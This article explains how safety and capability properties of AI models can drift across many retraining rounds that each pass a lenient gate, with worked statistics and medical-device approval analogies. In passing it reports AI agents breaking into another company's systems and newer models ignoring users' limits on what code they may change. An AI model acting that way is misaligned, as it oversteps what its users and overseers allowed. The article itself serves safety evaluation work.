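# Cumulative capability and value drift between evaluation checkpoints in repeated model retraining

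## Gates, evaluation checkpoints and repeated retraining

Developers rarely leave an AI model unchanged once it is in commercial use. They train it further, give it newer data or change the software around it, and each round produces a new version that may replace the one in service. They usually test a new version before switching to it, and every so often they examine the model much more thoroughly for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Over many rounds, the model can still change a lot from the version that was last examined this thoroughly. Drift is the total change in a model since a stated earlier version, either in its capability (what it can do) or in its values (what it tends to do when it could do otherwise, as far as its behaviour shows). Some researchers say "propensities" instead of "values".

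### One round of the loop

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant that finished training in January. CodeBot has no information about the software libraries released in March, and it keeps making a mistake that one team of users has corrected a hundred times.

Someone proposes training CodeBot further on recent code and on users' corrections. The developer runs that training from the current version's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds) to produce a candidate. The developer then puts the candidate through the gate, a test with a pass rule that decides whether it replaces the current version. The rule might require the candidate to solve at least as many programming tasks as the current version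 and to refuse nearly as many harmful requests from a fixed list. If the candidate fails, the developer discards it. If it passes, it becomes the current version, and the next proposed change applies to it. Each round of this process is called an iteration.

After the first successful iteration, the loop no longer uses the January model unless the developer keeps a copy and continues to compare candidates with it.

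A change to a model's harness also counts as an iteration, even if the weights stay the same. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn the model into an agent that can work through a long task on its own. Changes to it count because a better harness can make the same model far more useful, or more dangerous.

One model version can also shape the next through its training data, even if every version is trained from scratch. Quintin Pope's research agenda on AI systems that improve other AI systems describes a model that filters its successor's training data by removing texts it judges "factually implausible". If the model is slightly biased against some group of people, it will tend to keep texts hostile to that group and remove favourable ones. The successor then learns from more biased data and applies a stronger bias when it filters the data for the next model.

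*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a small version of the loop that the company runs as a standing test. With each release, Anthropic gives the new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and every rewrite has to pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not represent a speedup of real training. The correctness checks act as a gate, and they are about as good as a gate can be because Anthropic fixed them in advance and what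 counts as a correct result is clear. It is much harder to write a check for whether a model is still safe.

### The gate and the full evaluation

A gate has to be cheap because the developer runs it on every candidate, including those it ends up discarding. A full evaluation is a more demanding and thorough assessment of dangerous capabilities and behaviour, which the developer or an outside body runs only at intervals. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how experts test whether a model could give meaningful help to someone developing a biological weapon. They probe the model with increasingly sophisticated requests, measure how much dangerous information it gives out, and write a report. The Initiative observes that this work happens at checkpoints because it is expensive. An evaluation checkpoint is the point in time or in training at which someone runs a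 full evaluation.

The arrangement depends on the developer freezing the model between training and evaluation, so that evaluators examine the same model that users later receive. The evaluation report then applies until the next update. The Initiative worries most about continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while it serves users, so the evaluation starts to go out of date on the first day. It judges that the most advanced models do not yet learn continually at scale. But ordinary retraining also makes an evaluation out of date, one update at a time. If a developer fully evaluates one version and then releases five more after checking them only at the gate, the report describes a model that is no longer in use.

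Careful outside review takes months, and a developer can finish training new models in the meantime. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses AI capabilities and risks, published a judgement about the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, training runs for three unreleased models ended in July, in August–September and in September–October, so at least two ended after 15 July. METR knew about these models and had data on them.

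### Capability drift and value drift

CodeBot's capabilities can drift without anyone intending it. Some of its users are security researchers who discuss software vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot learns more about how to exploit those vulnerabilities from the conversations. The original evaluation found that it could give only limited help with known exploits, which is no longer true.

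Value drift doesn't require an attacker either. When CodeBot refuses a request, users sometimes object that they are security professionals who need the code for a penetration test, and often they are telling the truth. If the developer trains CodeBot towards whatever leaves users satisfied, CodeBot learns that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, and over thousands of interactions it refuses less and less. The Initiative describes both cases for a model that learns continually, but they apply equally to a developer who retrains on last month's conversations.

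Developers want retraining to increase a model's capability but leave its values where they put them, so the two kinds of drift call for different questions. Each new CodeBot is supposed to code better than the last, so a safety team learns very little from finding that capability has changed. The team needs to know when capability passes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. With values, any lasting change matters, even if it is small and the model is still well-behaved by most people's standards, because learning a new software library gives CodeBot no reason to become more willing to write malware. Developers do sometimes change a model's values on purpose, for instance to stop it refusing harmless requests. This makes drift harder to interpret, because someone then has to separate the intended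 change from any others that came with it.

Pope draws a related distinction between good first-order values, which a model has if it satisfies people's preferences within a single interaction, and good second-order values, which it has if it stays in line with those preferences over many rounds of interaction and learning. Training mostly gives feedback on single interactions, and so does a gate that only scores a candidate's answers one at a time.

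A model's capabilities and values are also stored in the same weights. As the Initiative puts it, there is no firewall between the parts of a network that hold safety training and the parts that hold skills, and training meant to improve a skill can overwrite a refusal. Value drift can also do more harm as capability grows. A slightly greater readiness to help with exploits does little harm while a model has little knowledge of them, but could do a great deal once the model has become expert. An evaluation that tracked only refusals would not detect this difference.

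### How far developers have automated the loop

All of this would matter less if a large team retrained the model once a year and checked everything by hand. In the GPT-4 period, Pope thought language models were quite far from human level at AI research and expected them to take over training data curation first. The developers' figures for 2026 show that language models have since taken on much of the engineering and part of the research.

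Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude; the company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity over quality. Human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge. When Anthropic ran that reviewer on its past code, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents. The reviewer is a useful filter, but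 about two-thirds of those bugs would have passed this model-run gate into the codebase used to build the next model.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated in more than 90% of it. The labels come from the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level an AI would identify a problem, work out and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involved. The company built the index from internal work records, including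 Slack messages. Around 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar evidence for the same month. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour; before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system,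 and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also showed that it can stop part of the loop when it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July.

These figures are self-reported, and both companies call their measures preliminary or imperfect. The figures measure code, tasks and experiments rather than iterations, though a faster loop is a reasonable inference from them. The dates of Anthropic's three training runs are closer to direct evidence, as is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times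 their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants.

An outside check is worth more than a company's own index, but outsiders cannot fully verify METR's check. Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify.

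In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that Anthropic went further in a 10 November filing than it had in August. The company said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of capability progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of progress.

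The practical worry for safety testing is a lack of time. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez), a podcast transcript about the METR findings, argues that a model that does more of the research brings its successor sooner, that the successor does even more, and that each round leaves less time to verify a model before it starts helping to build the next. Developers then have to rely more on the gate, because it is the check quick enough to run every time.

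### What a series of passes leaves open

A model can end up far from where it began even if every candidate passes the gate and the gate applies its rule correctly each time. The rule covers one candidate at a time, so changes that each pass can add up to a large change over the whole series.

There are four routes to that outcome:

- Tolerances add up. A gate that allows each candidate to be slightly worse than the version before it can allow, over many iterations, a loss that no developer would have accepted in one step.
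- The reference model moves. If the gate compares each candidate with the last accepted version, the standard shifts whenever the model does.
- Full evaluations come at long intervals. A fast-improving model can pass a capability threshold between two of them, and the developers' frameworks differ in how closely they space them.
- Tests weaken with reuse. Developers and training processes come to fit a test they meet again and again, so a pass means less than it once did, and every further decision is another chance of a mistaken pass, in which the gate accepts a candidate that breaks the gate's own rule.

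## How small permitted changes add up

When a gate compares each candidate with its predecessor, the developer allows some tolerance, so a candidate can score slightly worse and still pass. Test scores vary by chance, and a rule that the score must never fall would block about half of the candidates that are exactly as safe as their predecessors.

The true refusal rate of a version is the share of all possible harmful requests that it would refuse. Call this rate r₀ for the first version and rₙ for the version after n iterations. If each accepted candidate's true rate is at most a tolerance t below its predecessor's, we can conclude from n passes only that r₀ − rₙ is at most n × t. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the true rate could fall by as much as 25 points over 25 iterations.

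If each retrained model may be up to 1 point worse than the one before it, model C can be 2 points worse than model A even though B passed against A and C passed against B. This couldn't happen with zero tolerance, because if C is truly at least as good as B, and B is truly at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* explains that drug B can pass against A, C against B and D against C while D is inferior to A. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes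 a regulatory principle that a new drug should typically keep at least half of the existing drug's effect. If three successive drugs each kept exactly half of the previous drug's effect, the third would have an eighth of the original effect.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and each iteration lowers its true refusal rate by 0.4 percentage points. The developer tests the candidate and the current version on 10,000 harmful prompts each. The gate blocks the candidate if its measured refusal rate is more than 1 percentage point below the current version's.

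The measured fall will differ somewhat from the true fall because 10,000 prompts are only a sample. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For two versions with true refusal rates p and q, each tested on a fresh sample of N prompts, it equals √(p(1−p)/N + q(1−q)/N). For the first candidate, with p = 0.98 and q = 0.976, it is 0.21 points. The true fall of 0.4 points is almost three standard errors inside the 1-point limit, so the candidate passes 99.8% of the time. The standard error grows as the refusal rate falls from 98%, so later candidates fail a little more often.

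| Iteration | True refusal rate | Standard error, against last version | Chance of passing against last version | True loss since first version | Standard error, against first version | Chance of passing against first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 0.21 points | 99.8% | 0.4 points | 0.21 points | 99.8% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 0.23 points | 99.6% | 0.8 points | 0.22 points | 82% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 0.24 points | 99.4% | 1.2 points | 0.22 points | 19% |
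| 4 | 96.4% | 0.26 points | 99.0% | 1.6 points | 0.23 points | 0.5% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 0.33 points | 96% | 4.0 points | 0.28 points | below 0.1% |
| 25 | 88.0% | 0.46 points | 91% | 10.0 points | 0.35 points | below 0.1% |

After 25 iterations the model refuses 88% of harmful requests, so it complies with 12 in every 100, up from 2. Every candidate was correctly accepted, because each really is within 1 point of its predecessor.

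Comparing each candidate with the first version, using the same tolerance and number of prompts, would probably have ended the series early. This gate blocks the third candidate about four times in five. It can also block the first or second, so the probability that the series stops by the third iteration is roughly 85%.

Using more prompts wouldn't improve the gate that compares each candidate only with the last version. With a million prompts, the measured fall would be very close to 0.4 points every time, and every candidate would pass. Requiring strong evidence that the true fall is within the margin, as Feng and colleagues do, helps somewhat more than requiring only that the measured fall is. If the developer applied such a test here at the usual 5% error rate, the first candidate would pass about 89% of the time and the twenty-fifth about 37%. But this protection comes from measurement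 uncertainty, so it also disappears as the number of prompts grows.

### What a single comparison can detect

The developer could instead drop the tolerance and block any candidate whose refusal rate has fallen by a statistically significant amount. With 10,000 prompts per version and a one-sided 5% test, the chance of detecting a true fall of 0.4 points (the test's power) is about 61% for the first candidate and 22% for the twenty-fifth. To reach the conventional 80%, the developer would need roughly 17,000 prompts per version at the start and 80,000 by the end. The total loss from the first version, however, is already more than five standard errors after three iterations.

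Published results have similar margins. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 points) of requests that violated company policy, up from 97.27% (±0.43 points) for Claude Opus 4. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 0.5 points, so this improvement was large enough to stand out, but a loss of 0.4 points would have been hard to distinguish from no change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls most of the new model's regressions on disallowed content "not statistically significant", which means that chance could explain them, though they could still be real.

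Small test sets push developers towards wide tolerances. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, built an automated loop that attacks a model, trains it on the successful attacks and puts the results through a gate. The gate measures benign compliance, the share of harmless requests that the model answers in full, on only 50 prompts, with a tolerance of 3 points. Each prompt is worth 2 points, so a candidate can lose one answer but not two. For a model that complies 96% of the time, the difference between two independent samples of 50 prompts would have a standard error of 3.9 points, which is more than the tolerance.

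Zheng and colleagues measure this loss from the initial model, however. *Safin-1.5* (2026), from the same laboratory in Shanghai, explains that this prevents small losses within the tolerance from accumulating across rounds. One tolerance in ReSI is measured from the current model instead. If fewer than 5% of the held-out attacks on that model succeed, the gate tests for improvement against a harder kind of attack and allows the success rate on the original kind to rise by up to 2 points. These increases could add up, but only to a measured rate of about 7%, because the gate requires the rate to fall once it reaches 5%. For all four models that Zheng and colleagues trained, the original kind of attack succeeded less often at the end than at the start, and no model went through more than three accepted rounds.

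Errors that make two versions look more alike also make a gate easier to pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Grading errors have a comparable effect on a refusal test. If a grader mislabels a random 10% of both versions' answers, the measured difference is on average a fifth smaller than the true one. A true fall of 1.2 points then measures 0.96 on average, which is within a 1-point limit.

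### Steady and undirected drift

The worked example assumes steady drift, in which every iteration moves the refusal rate in the same direction. Steady drift grows in proportion to n, so 0.4 points per iteration adds up to 10 points after 25 iterations and would add up to 40 after 100.

Now suppose each iteration moves the rate by 0.4 points but is equally likely to raise or lower it. This is undirected drift. The average change is zero, and the variances of independent steps add, so the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of n. After 25 iterations it is 0.4 × √25, or 2 points, and after 100 it is 4. (A model that starts at 98% can't gain more than 2 points, so near the ceiling the steps cannot stay symmetrical for long.)

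Most real series probably combine random and steady changes. If random steps of 0.4 points come with a steady loss of 0.1 points per iteration, the random part is larger at first. Both reach 1.6 points after 16 iterations, and after 100 the steady loss is 10 points against a random spread of 4. Detecting a loss of 0.1 points in a single comparison with 80% power would take about 250,000 prompts per version. A developer who examines one iteration at a time could therefore see only noise while the model steadily gets worse.

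### What gives drift a direction

Training pressure is the most obvious possible cause. If training rewards completed tasks, a refusal earns nothing, and any update that makes the model slightly more willing to act will tend to raise its score. CodeBot, the hypothetical assistant that learned to give way when users objected to a refusal, drifts for this reason. Selection can have the same effect without any change to the training. If a developer trains several models and keeps the one with the highest task score, and less cautious models tend to score higher, each round of selection favours less caution.

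Safety training can make models less willing to answer harmless requests. After Zheng and colleagues rewarded four models for resisting attacks, two of them each scored 2.8 points lower on a 250-prompt test of such requests.

Drift can also have a direction when nobody rewards the model for refusing less. Developers train refusal behaviour deliberately, and it shares weights with the model's skills, so an update aimed at something else has more ways to damage it than to improve it. Feng and colleagues list ordinary commercial reasons why a maker of medical software might propose slightly worse versions, such as making the product cheaper or simpler by using fewer inputs. They add that a developer can also propose worse versions unintentionally by repeatedly overfitting to the training data.

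Released models offer some evidence that changes between versions tend in the same direction. OpenAI replayed recorded internal coding sessions with GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, and estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories. The significant increases included ignoring users' limits on what code it could change and acting when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this behaviour was low in severity. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was comparable to its predecessor's, but noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer. Rewarding models for finishing tasks would produce both changes, though neither developer traced them to that cause.

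### Trying again after a block

In the worked example, the chance that all 25 candidates pass the gate at the first attempt is only about 29%. But if the developer repeats a blocked candidate's training with a different random seed, the new candidate will probably have much the same true loss and at least a 90% chance of passing. On average, the developer needs about 26 attempts to get 25 acceptances, and the refusal rate still ends at 88%.

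Retries also raise the chance that a candidate that breaks the rule will pass. Suppose an iteration lowers the true rate from 98% to 96.8%, which is beyond the tolerance. This candidate has a 19% chance of passing. If the loop can make four attempts, each with the same true loss and an independent measurement error, the chance that at least one passes is 56%.

ReSI allows up to three revisions after a failed first trial for each of its two shortlisted training recipes, and the count restarts if training moves on to a reinforcement-learning stage. All trials use the same validation prompts and thresholds. However, a revision can fix the fault that caused the failure. If a candidate refuses too many harmless requests, for example, the loop adds harmless counterparts of the attack prompts to the training data. For all four models, the loop stopped when no candidate in the next round passed.

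*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating a successor independently of the scores that selected it. In the example with four attempts, requiring a second pass on fresh prompts would cut the chance of accepting the bad candidate from 56% to about 13%. This requirement would do very little to stop candidates that lose 0.4 points, because the rule allows a loss of that size.

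### Whether gains cancel losses

Improvements accumulate too, so a model can get safer over time on the properties that its developer measures and works on. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 compares four successive models on nine categories of disallowed content, using prompts chosen to be difficult. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking in six of the nine but higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking in seven. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Thinking, it acknowledged light regressions on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and said it was working on them. By GPT-5.2, the harassment score had risen from 0.706 to 0.810 and the hate score from 0.808 to 0.927, though the score for sexual content barely moved. In Feng and colleagues' simulation of medical software, comparison with the last version was the better method when the proposed models included improvements as well as deteriorations.

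Gains cancel losses only when both fall on the same property. A model might refuse more requests for help with fraud and fewer for help with weapons, yet keep the same overall refusal rate. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point about robots, where a net gain can hide failures on cases that the previous version handled correctly. Requiring every candidate to improve on some measure doesn't prevent losses from accumulating either. Suppose one candidate loses 0.4 points on refusals and gains 0.2 on coding, and the next gains 0.2 on refusals and loses 0.4 on coding. Each improved on one measure and stayed within a 1-point tolerance on the other, but after two iterations the model is 0.2 points worse on both.

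A developer also can't count on repairs to a property that no test measures. The tolerance for changes in such a property is in effect unlimited, so nothing counters the drift when successive updates push it in the same direction. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that fine-tuning for a single task may change a model's refusals outside that task, where a gate built around the task wouldn't detect the change.

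Behaviour can also change a great deal in one generation. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested pairs of older and newer models on the same scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose by 22.8 points between two Grok models and by 14.9 between two GPT models. The changes in the Kimi, Qwen and Claude Opus pairs were within sampling noise, including an increase of 4.5 points for the smaller Qwen model. The paper speculates that heavy optimisation for capability may leave small models less room for safety training, but doesn't test this. Since each pair covers only one step between generations, the results don't show whether the smaller changes would cancel or add up over several generations.

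## Comparing a new version with the last one, a fixed baseline or an absolute limit

In the worked example, comparing candidates with the first version instead of the last one would probably have stopped a decline that otherwise ran for 25 iterations. A developer can also compare each candidate with every version approved so far. All of these comparisons with earlier versions are relative criteria. An absolute criterion compares the candidate with a fixed level, such as a refusal rate of 95%.

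### How far each reference lets a model drift

The table shows how far a model's true score on some measure could fall if the gate never made a mistake. The tolerance is t, and n is the number of accepted candidates.

| Each candidate compared with | Lowest possible true score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | n × t below the first version | Small losses add up |
| The first version | t below the first version | Later gains have no protection |
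| Every approved version | t below the best score of any approved version | The developer must keep and rerun old versions, and approvals are slower |
| A fixed level | The fixed level | Someone has to choose and defend the level |

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests at first, improves to 98% over several iterations, and then loses less than 1 point in each later iteration. The developer's gate allows a drop of up to 1 point. Comparing each candidate with the last version would let the decline continue indefinitely. Comparing it with the first version would stop the decline only at 89%, after the model had lost everything it had gained. Comparing it with every approved version would stop the decline at 97%. A fixed floor of 95% would also stop the decline, but it would have prevented the developer from releasing the original model.

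Comparing a candidate with an absolute limit takes the fewest prompts, because only the candidate's score is uncertain. With 10,000 prompts and a refusal rate of 98%, the standard error is 0.14 points for one version's score and 0.20 for the difference between two such versions. Storing the first version's score instead of running that version again would also reduce the number of prompts, but any random error in that score would then affect every later comparison. If the first version scored 0.3 points too high, the limit for every later candidate would be 0.3 points too strict.

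A gate that compares each candidate with every approved version is harder to pass when it uses several measures, because the candidate has to stay within the tolerance of the best score on each one, even if different versions achieved those scores. For example, if one version was unusually good at refusing harmful requests and another was unusually helpful, the next candidate has to come close to the first on refusals and the second on helpfulness.

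These bounds are for properties that should not get worse, such as refusals. Capping the increase in dangerous capability since the first version would soon block many useful candidates, while capping only the increase since the last version would let it grow indefinitely. Capability thresholds are therefore usually absolute, although some developers' safety frameworks use relative terms to decide when the next full evaluation is due.

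### Bio-creep in drug trials

Bio-creep is hard to avoid in medicine because giving patients a placebo can be unethical when an effective drug already exists. In those cases, researchers compare the new drug with the existing one in a non-inferiority trial.

The permitted losses can be large. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart-treatment trials, found that trials comparing stents or valves from different manufacturers often had relative margins above 1.5. With a margin of 1.5, a new device could have up to 1.5 times the old one's rate of bad outcomes and still count as non-inferior.

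A non-inferiority trial can also pass a bad drug because the trial is poor. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial that can't distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one will probably fail to show that a new drug is better, but may well show that it is "not worse". The European Medicines Agency has suggested including a placebo group where possible, so that researchers can check whether the trial can detect a difference.

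The same weakness affects a relative gate for AI models. If a refusal test is so easy that every version scores 100%, no candidate will look worse than its predecessor. A developer could check for this by also testing a copy of the model with deliberately weakened safety training. If that copy passes too, the test isn't measuring anything useful. This check would be much easier to arrange than a placebo group, which leaves some patients without treatment.

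*A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the existing drug. This ties later comparisons to a fixed baseline. Drug researchers must rely on historical data for this because they can't repeat the original trials for each new drug. An AI developer that has kept the first version can test it again alongside every candidate.

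### A simulation of the approval rules

Feng and colleagues compared several of these references using simulated medical software. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting manufacturers of machine-learning devices describe planned updates in advance, together with a procedure for checking them. Once the FDA approved the plan, the manufacturer could deploy updates without further review. The proposal didn't specify a checking procedure, so Feng and colleagues tested some possibilities.

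The simulated software classifies each patient as having a condition or not. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it classifies correctly, and its specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it classifies correctly. At every time point the manufacturer proposes a new version, and an automatic rule approves or rejects it based on newly collected patient data. A new version is acceptable relative to a reference model if it is no more than 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one.

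The Reset rule compares a candidate with the last approved version, and the Baseline rule compares it with the first version. Both use a conventional 5% error rate for each test, with no limit on errors over the whole series. For comparison, the simulations also include Fixed, which always keeps the first version, and Blind, which approves every candidate.

BAC ("bad approval count") requires a candidate to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. In these simulations, its error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Testing a candidate uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once that test has left the window. BAC compares the candidate with the old versions in a fixed order, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failed comparison, so it doesn't have to divide the candidate's share of the budget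 among them.

BABR, or "bad approval and benchmark ratios", works similarly but rewards improvement. When tests show that an approved version is better than the current benchmark, that version becomes the new benchmark and the error budget grows. Feng and colleagues didn't base the reward on the number of approvals, because a manufacturer could inflate that number by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

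They ran each simulation 50 times. For two of the simulations, the table gives the average specificity and sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Rule | Reference | Slowly worsening proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None (keeps the first version) | 0.787 and 0.788 | 0.697 and 0.697 |
| Reset | Last approved version | 0.719 and 0.715 | 0.801 and 0.801 |
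| Baseline | First version | 0.778 and 0.779 | 0.749 and 0.749 |
| BAC | Every approved version | 0.781 and 0.778 | 0.799 and 0.799 |
| BABR | Every approved version, plus a benchmark | 0.782 and 0.777 | 0.799 and 0.799 |
| Blind | None (approves everything) | Not reported | 0.712 and 0.711 |

The simulation with worsening proposals ran for 200 time points. Each proposal was 0.025 worse than the current version on either sensitivity or specificity and 0.0125 better on the other, and the two measures alternated. Every proposal was therefore acceptable relative to the version it would replace, but after two approvals the software was 0.0125 worse on both measures. Reset approved about nine updates per run. By the end, specificity had fallen by 0.068 and sensitivity by 0.073, so the final version would have failed the 0.05 tolerance if compared with the first. BAC approved about one update per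 run and lost very little on either measure.

Baseline also did well with worsening proposals. If Feng and colleagues had ended their study there, it would have supported comparing every new version with the first.

### When the first version is a poor baseline

In the simulation with rising and falling proposals, the software started at only 0.697 on both measures. The proposals improved for the first 15 of 100 time points, then alternated between ten of decline and ten of improvement. Feng and colleagues consider this more realistic because a manufacturer is unlikely to submit only bad updates.

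Baseline performed much like approving everything. Once the software had improved to around 0.80, a new version could lose almost all of that gain and still look better than the first version. Baseline approved about 42 updates per run, and the software's quality rose and fell with the proposals. Reset approved about three updates per run and blocked most of the later declines, because after each approved improvement it compared the next candidate with the improved version.

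Reset was partly protected because the proposals' sensitivity and specificity appear to have risen and fallen together, and Reset rejects a proposal that is worse on both. In the other simulation, every proposal improved one measure but worsened the other by more. An AI developer can't assume that its updates will follow the safer pattern, in which the measures move together, because a model's skills and refusals share the same weights.

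BAC performs well in both simulations, although its advantage over Reset disappears when the proposals rise and fall. Averaged over all 100 time points, specificity was 0.790 under Reset and 0.786 under BAC. An AI developer could get much of the same protection more simply by moving its baseline forward only when a version has shown a clear improvement, and never moving it back. ReSI, the automated loop described earlier, instead keeps the initial model as its baseline for benign compliance, as does SAHOO, a method for monitoring models that repeatedly improve themselves. A fixed baseline works for a property the developer wants to preserve, but it doesn't protect later improvements.

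### The price of controlling errors

Strict approval rules also delay good updates. In one simulation, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of patient data. All the rules that allowed updates ended with a specificity of about 0.95 or 0.96, but some took longer to get there. Average specificity over the whole series was 0.928 with Blind, 0.879 with Reset and 0.858 with BAC, so patients would have spent longer with inferior software under BAC.

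The rules differed less when each proposal improved both measures by 4 percentage points over the current version. Average specificity over 20 time points was then 0.790 with Blind, 0.770 with Reset and 0.753 with BAC.

BAC is slow to approve candidates because it has to spread its error budget across many of them. If it divides a budget of 0.2 evenly over a 15-point window, each candidate can have only a little over a 1% chance of passing by mistake, compared with 5% under Reset, so it needs stronger evidence to pass. Extending the window to cover the whole future would make BAC even slower, because it would keep using up its budget without recovering any, until it could hardly approve anything.

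With a finite window, though, the limit on errors applies to each window separately. A rule that made as many bad approvals as BAC permits would make two or three over 200 time points, and more if the series continued.

For this reason, Feng and colleagues conclude that an automated rule can't control errors indefinitely without seriously slowing good updates. They suggest that a manufacturer who wants both might have to give up full automation. For example, experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, while an automated rule handles the updates in between. AI developers do something similar when they use a gate between full evaluations, although an AI model may change far more in two years than a blood test does. Later work on error budgets deals with the same trade-off.

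The guarantees also depend on conditions staying fairly constant. In another simulation, every proposed version was worse than the current one on average but looked better during some periods. BAC sometimes approved these versions, and average specificity fell to 0.687, compared with 0.711 for software that never changed. Similarly, a month of unusually simple requests could make a new version of a chatbot look better than its predecessors, and comparing it with every one of them wouldn't help.

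### A hip implant and its 95 ancestors

Feng and colleagues simulated what might happen if regulators relied on repeated comparisons. The FDA already relied on them for many physical devices. Under its 510(k) route, a manufacturer can bring a device to the US market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called a predicate, which may itself have reached the market the same way.

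One such device was the DePuy ASR XL, a hip replacement in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates back more than five decades, through 95 devices. The claim of equivalence for its metal-on-metal joint ultimately rested on three hip implants from before 1976. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hip implants.

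The ASR XL also combined features that no single predicate had. Its manufacturer compared the porous surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball with different earlier devices, a practice called "split predicates". Some of the predicates for the large ball were partial hip replacements, in which the ball moves against the patient's own cartilage rather than metal.

In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009 and recalled it worldwide in 2010. Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since after nine months the device was already doing noticeably worse than conventional hips in the Australian registry.

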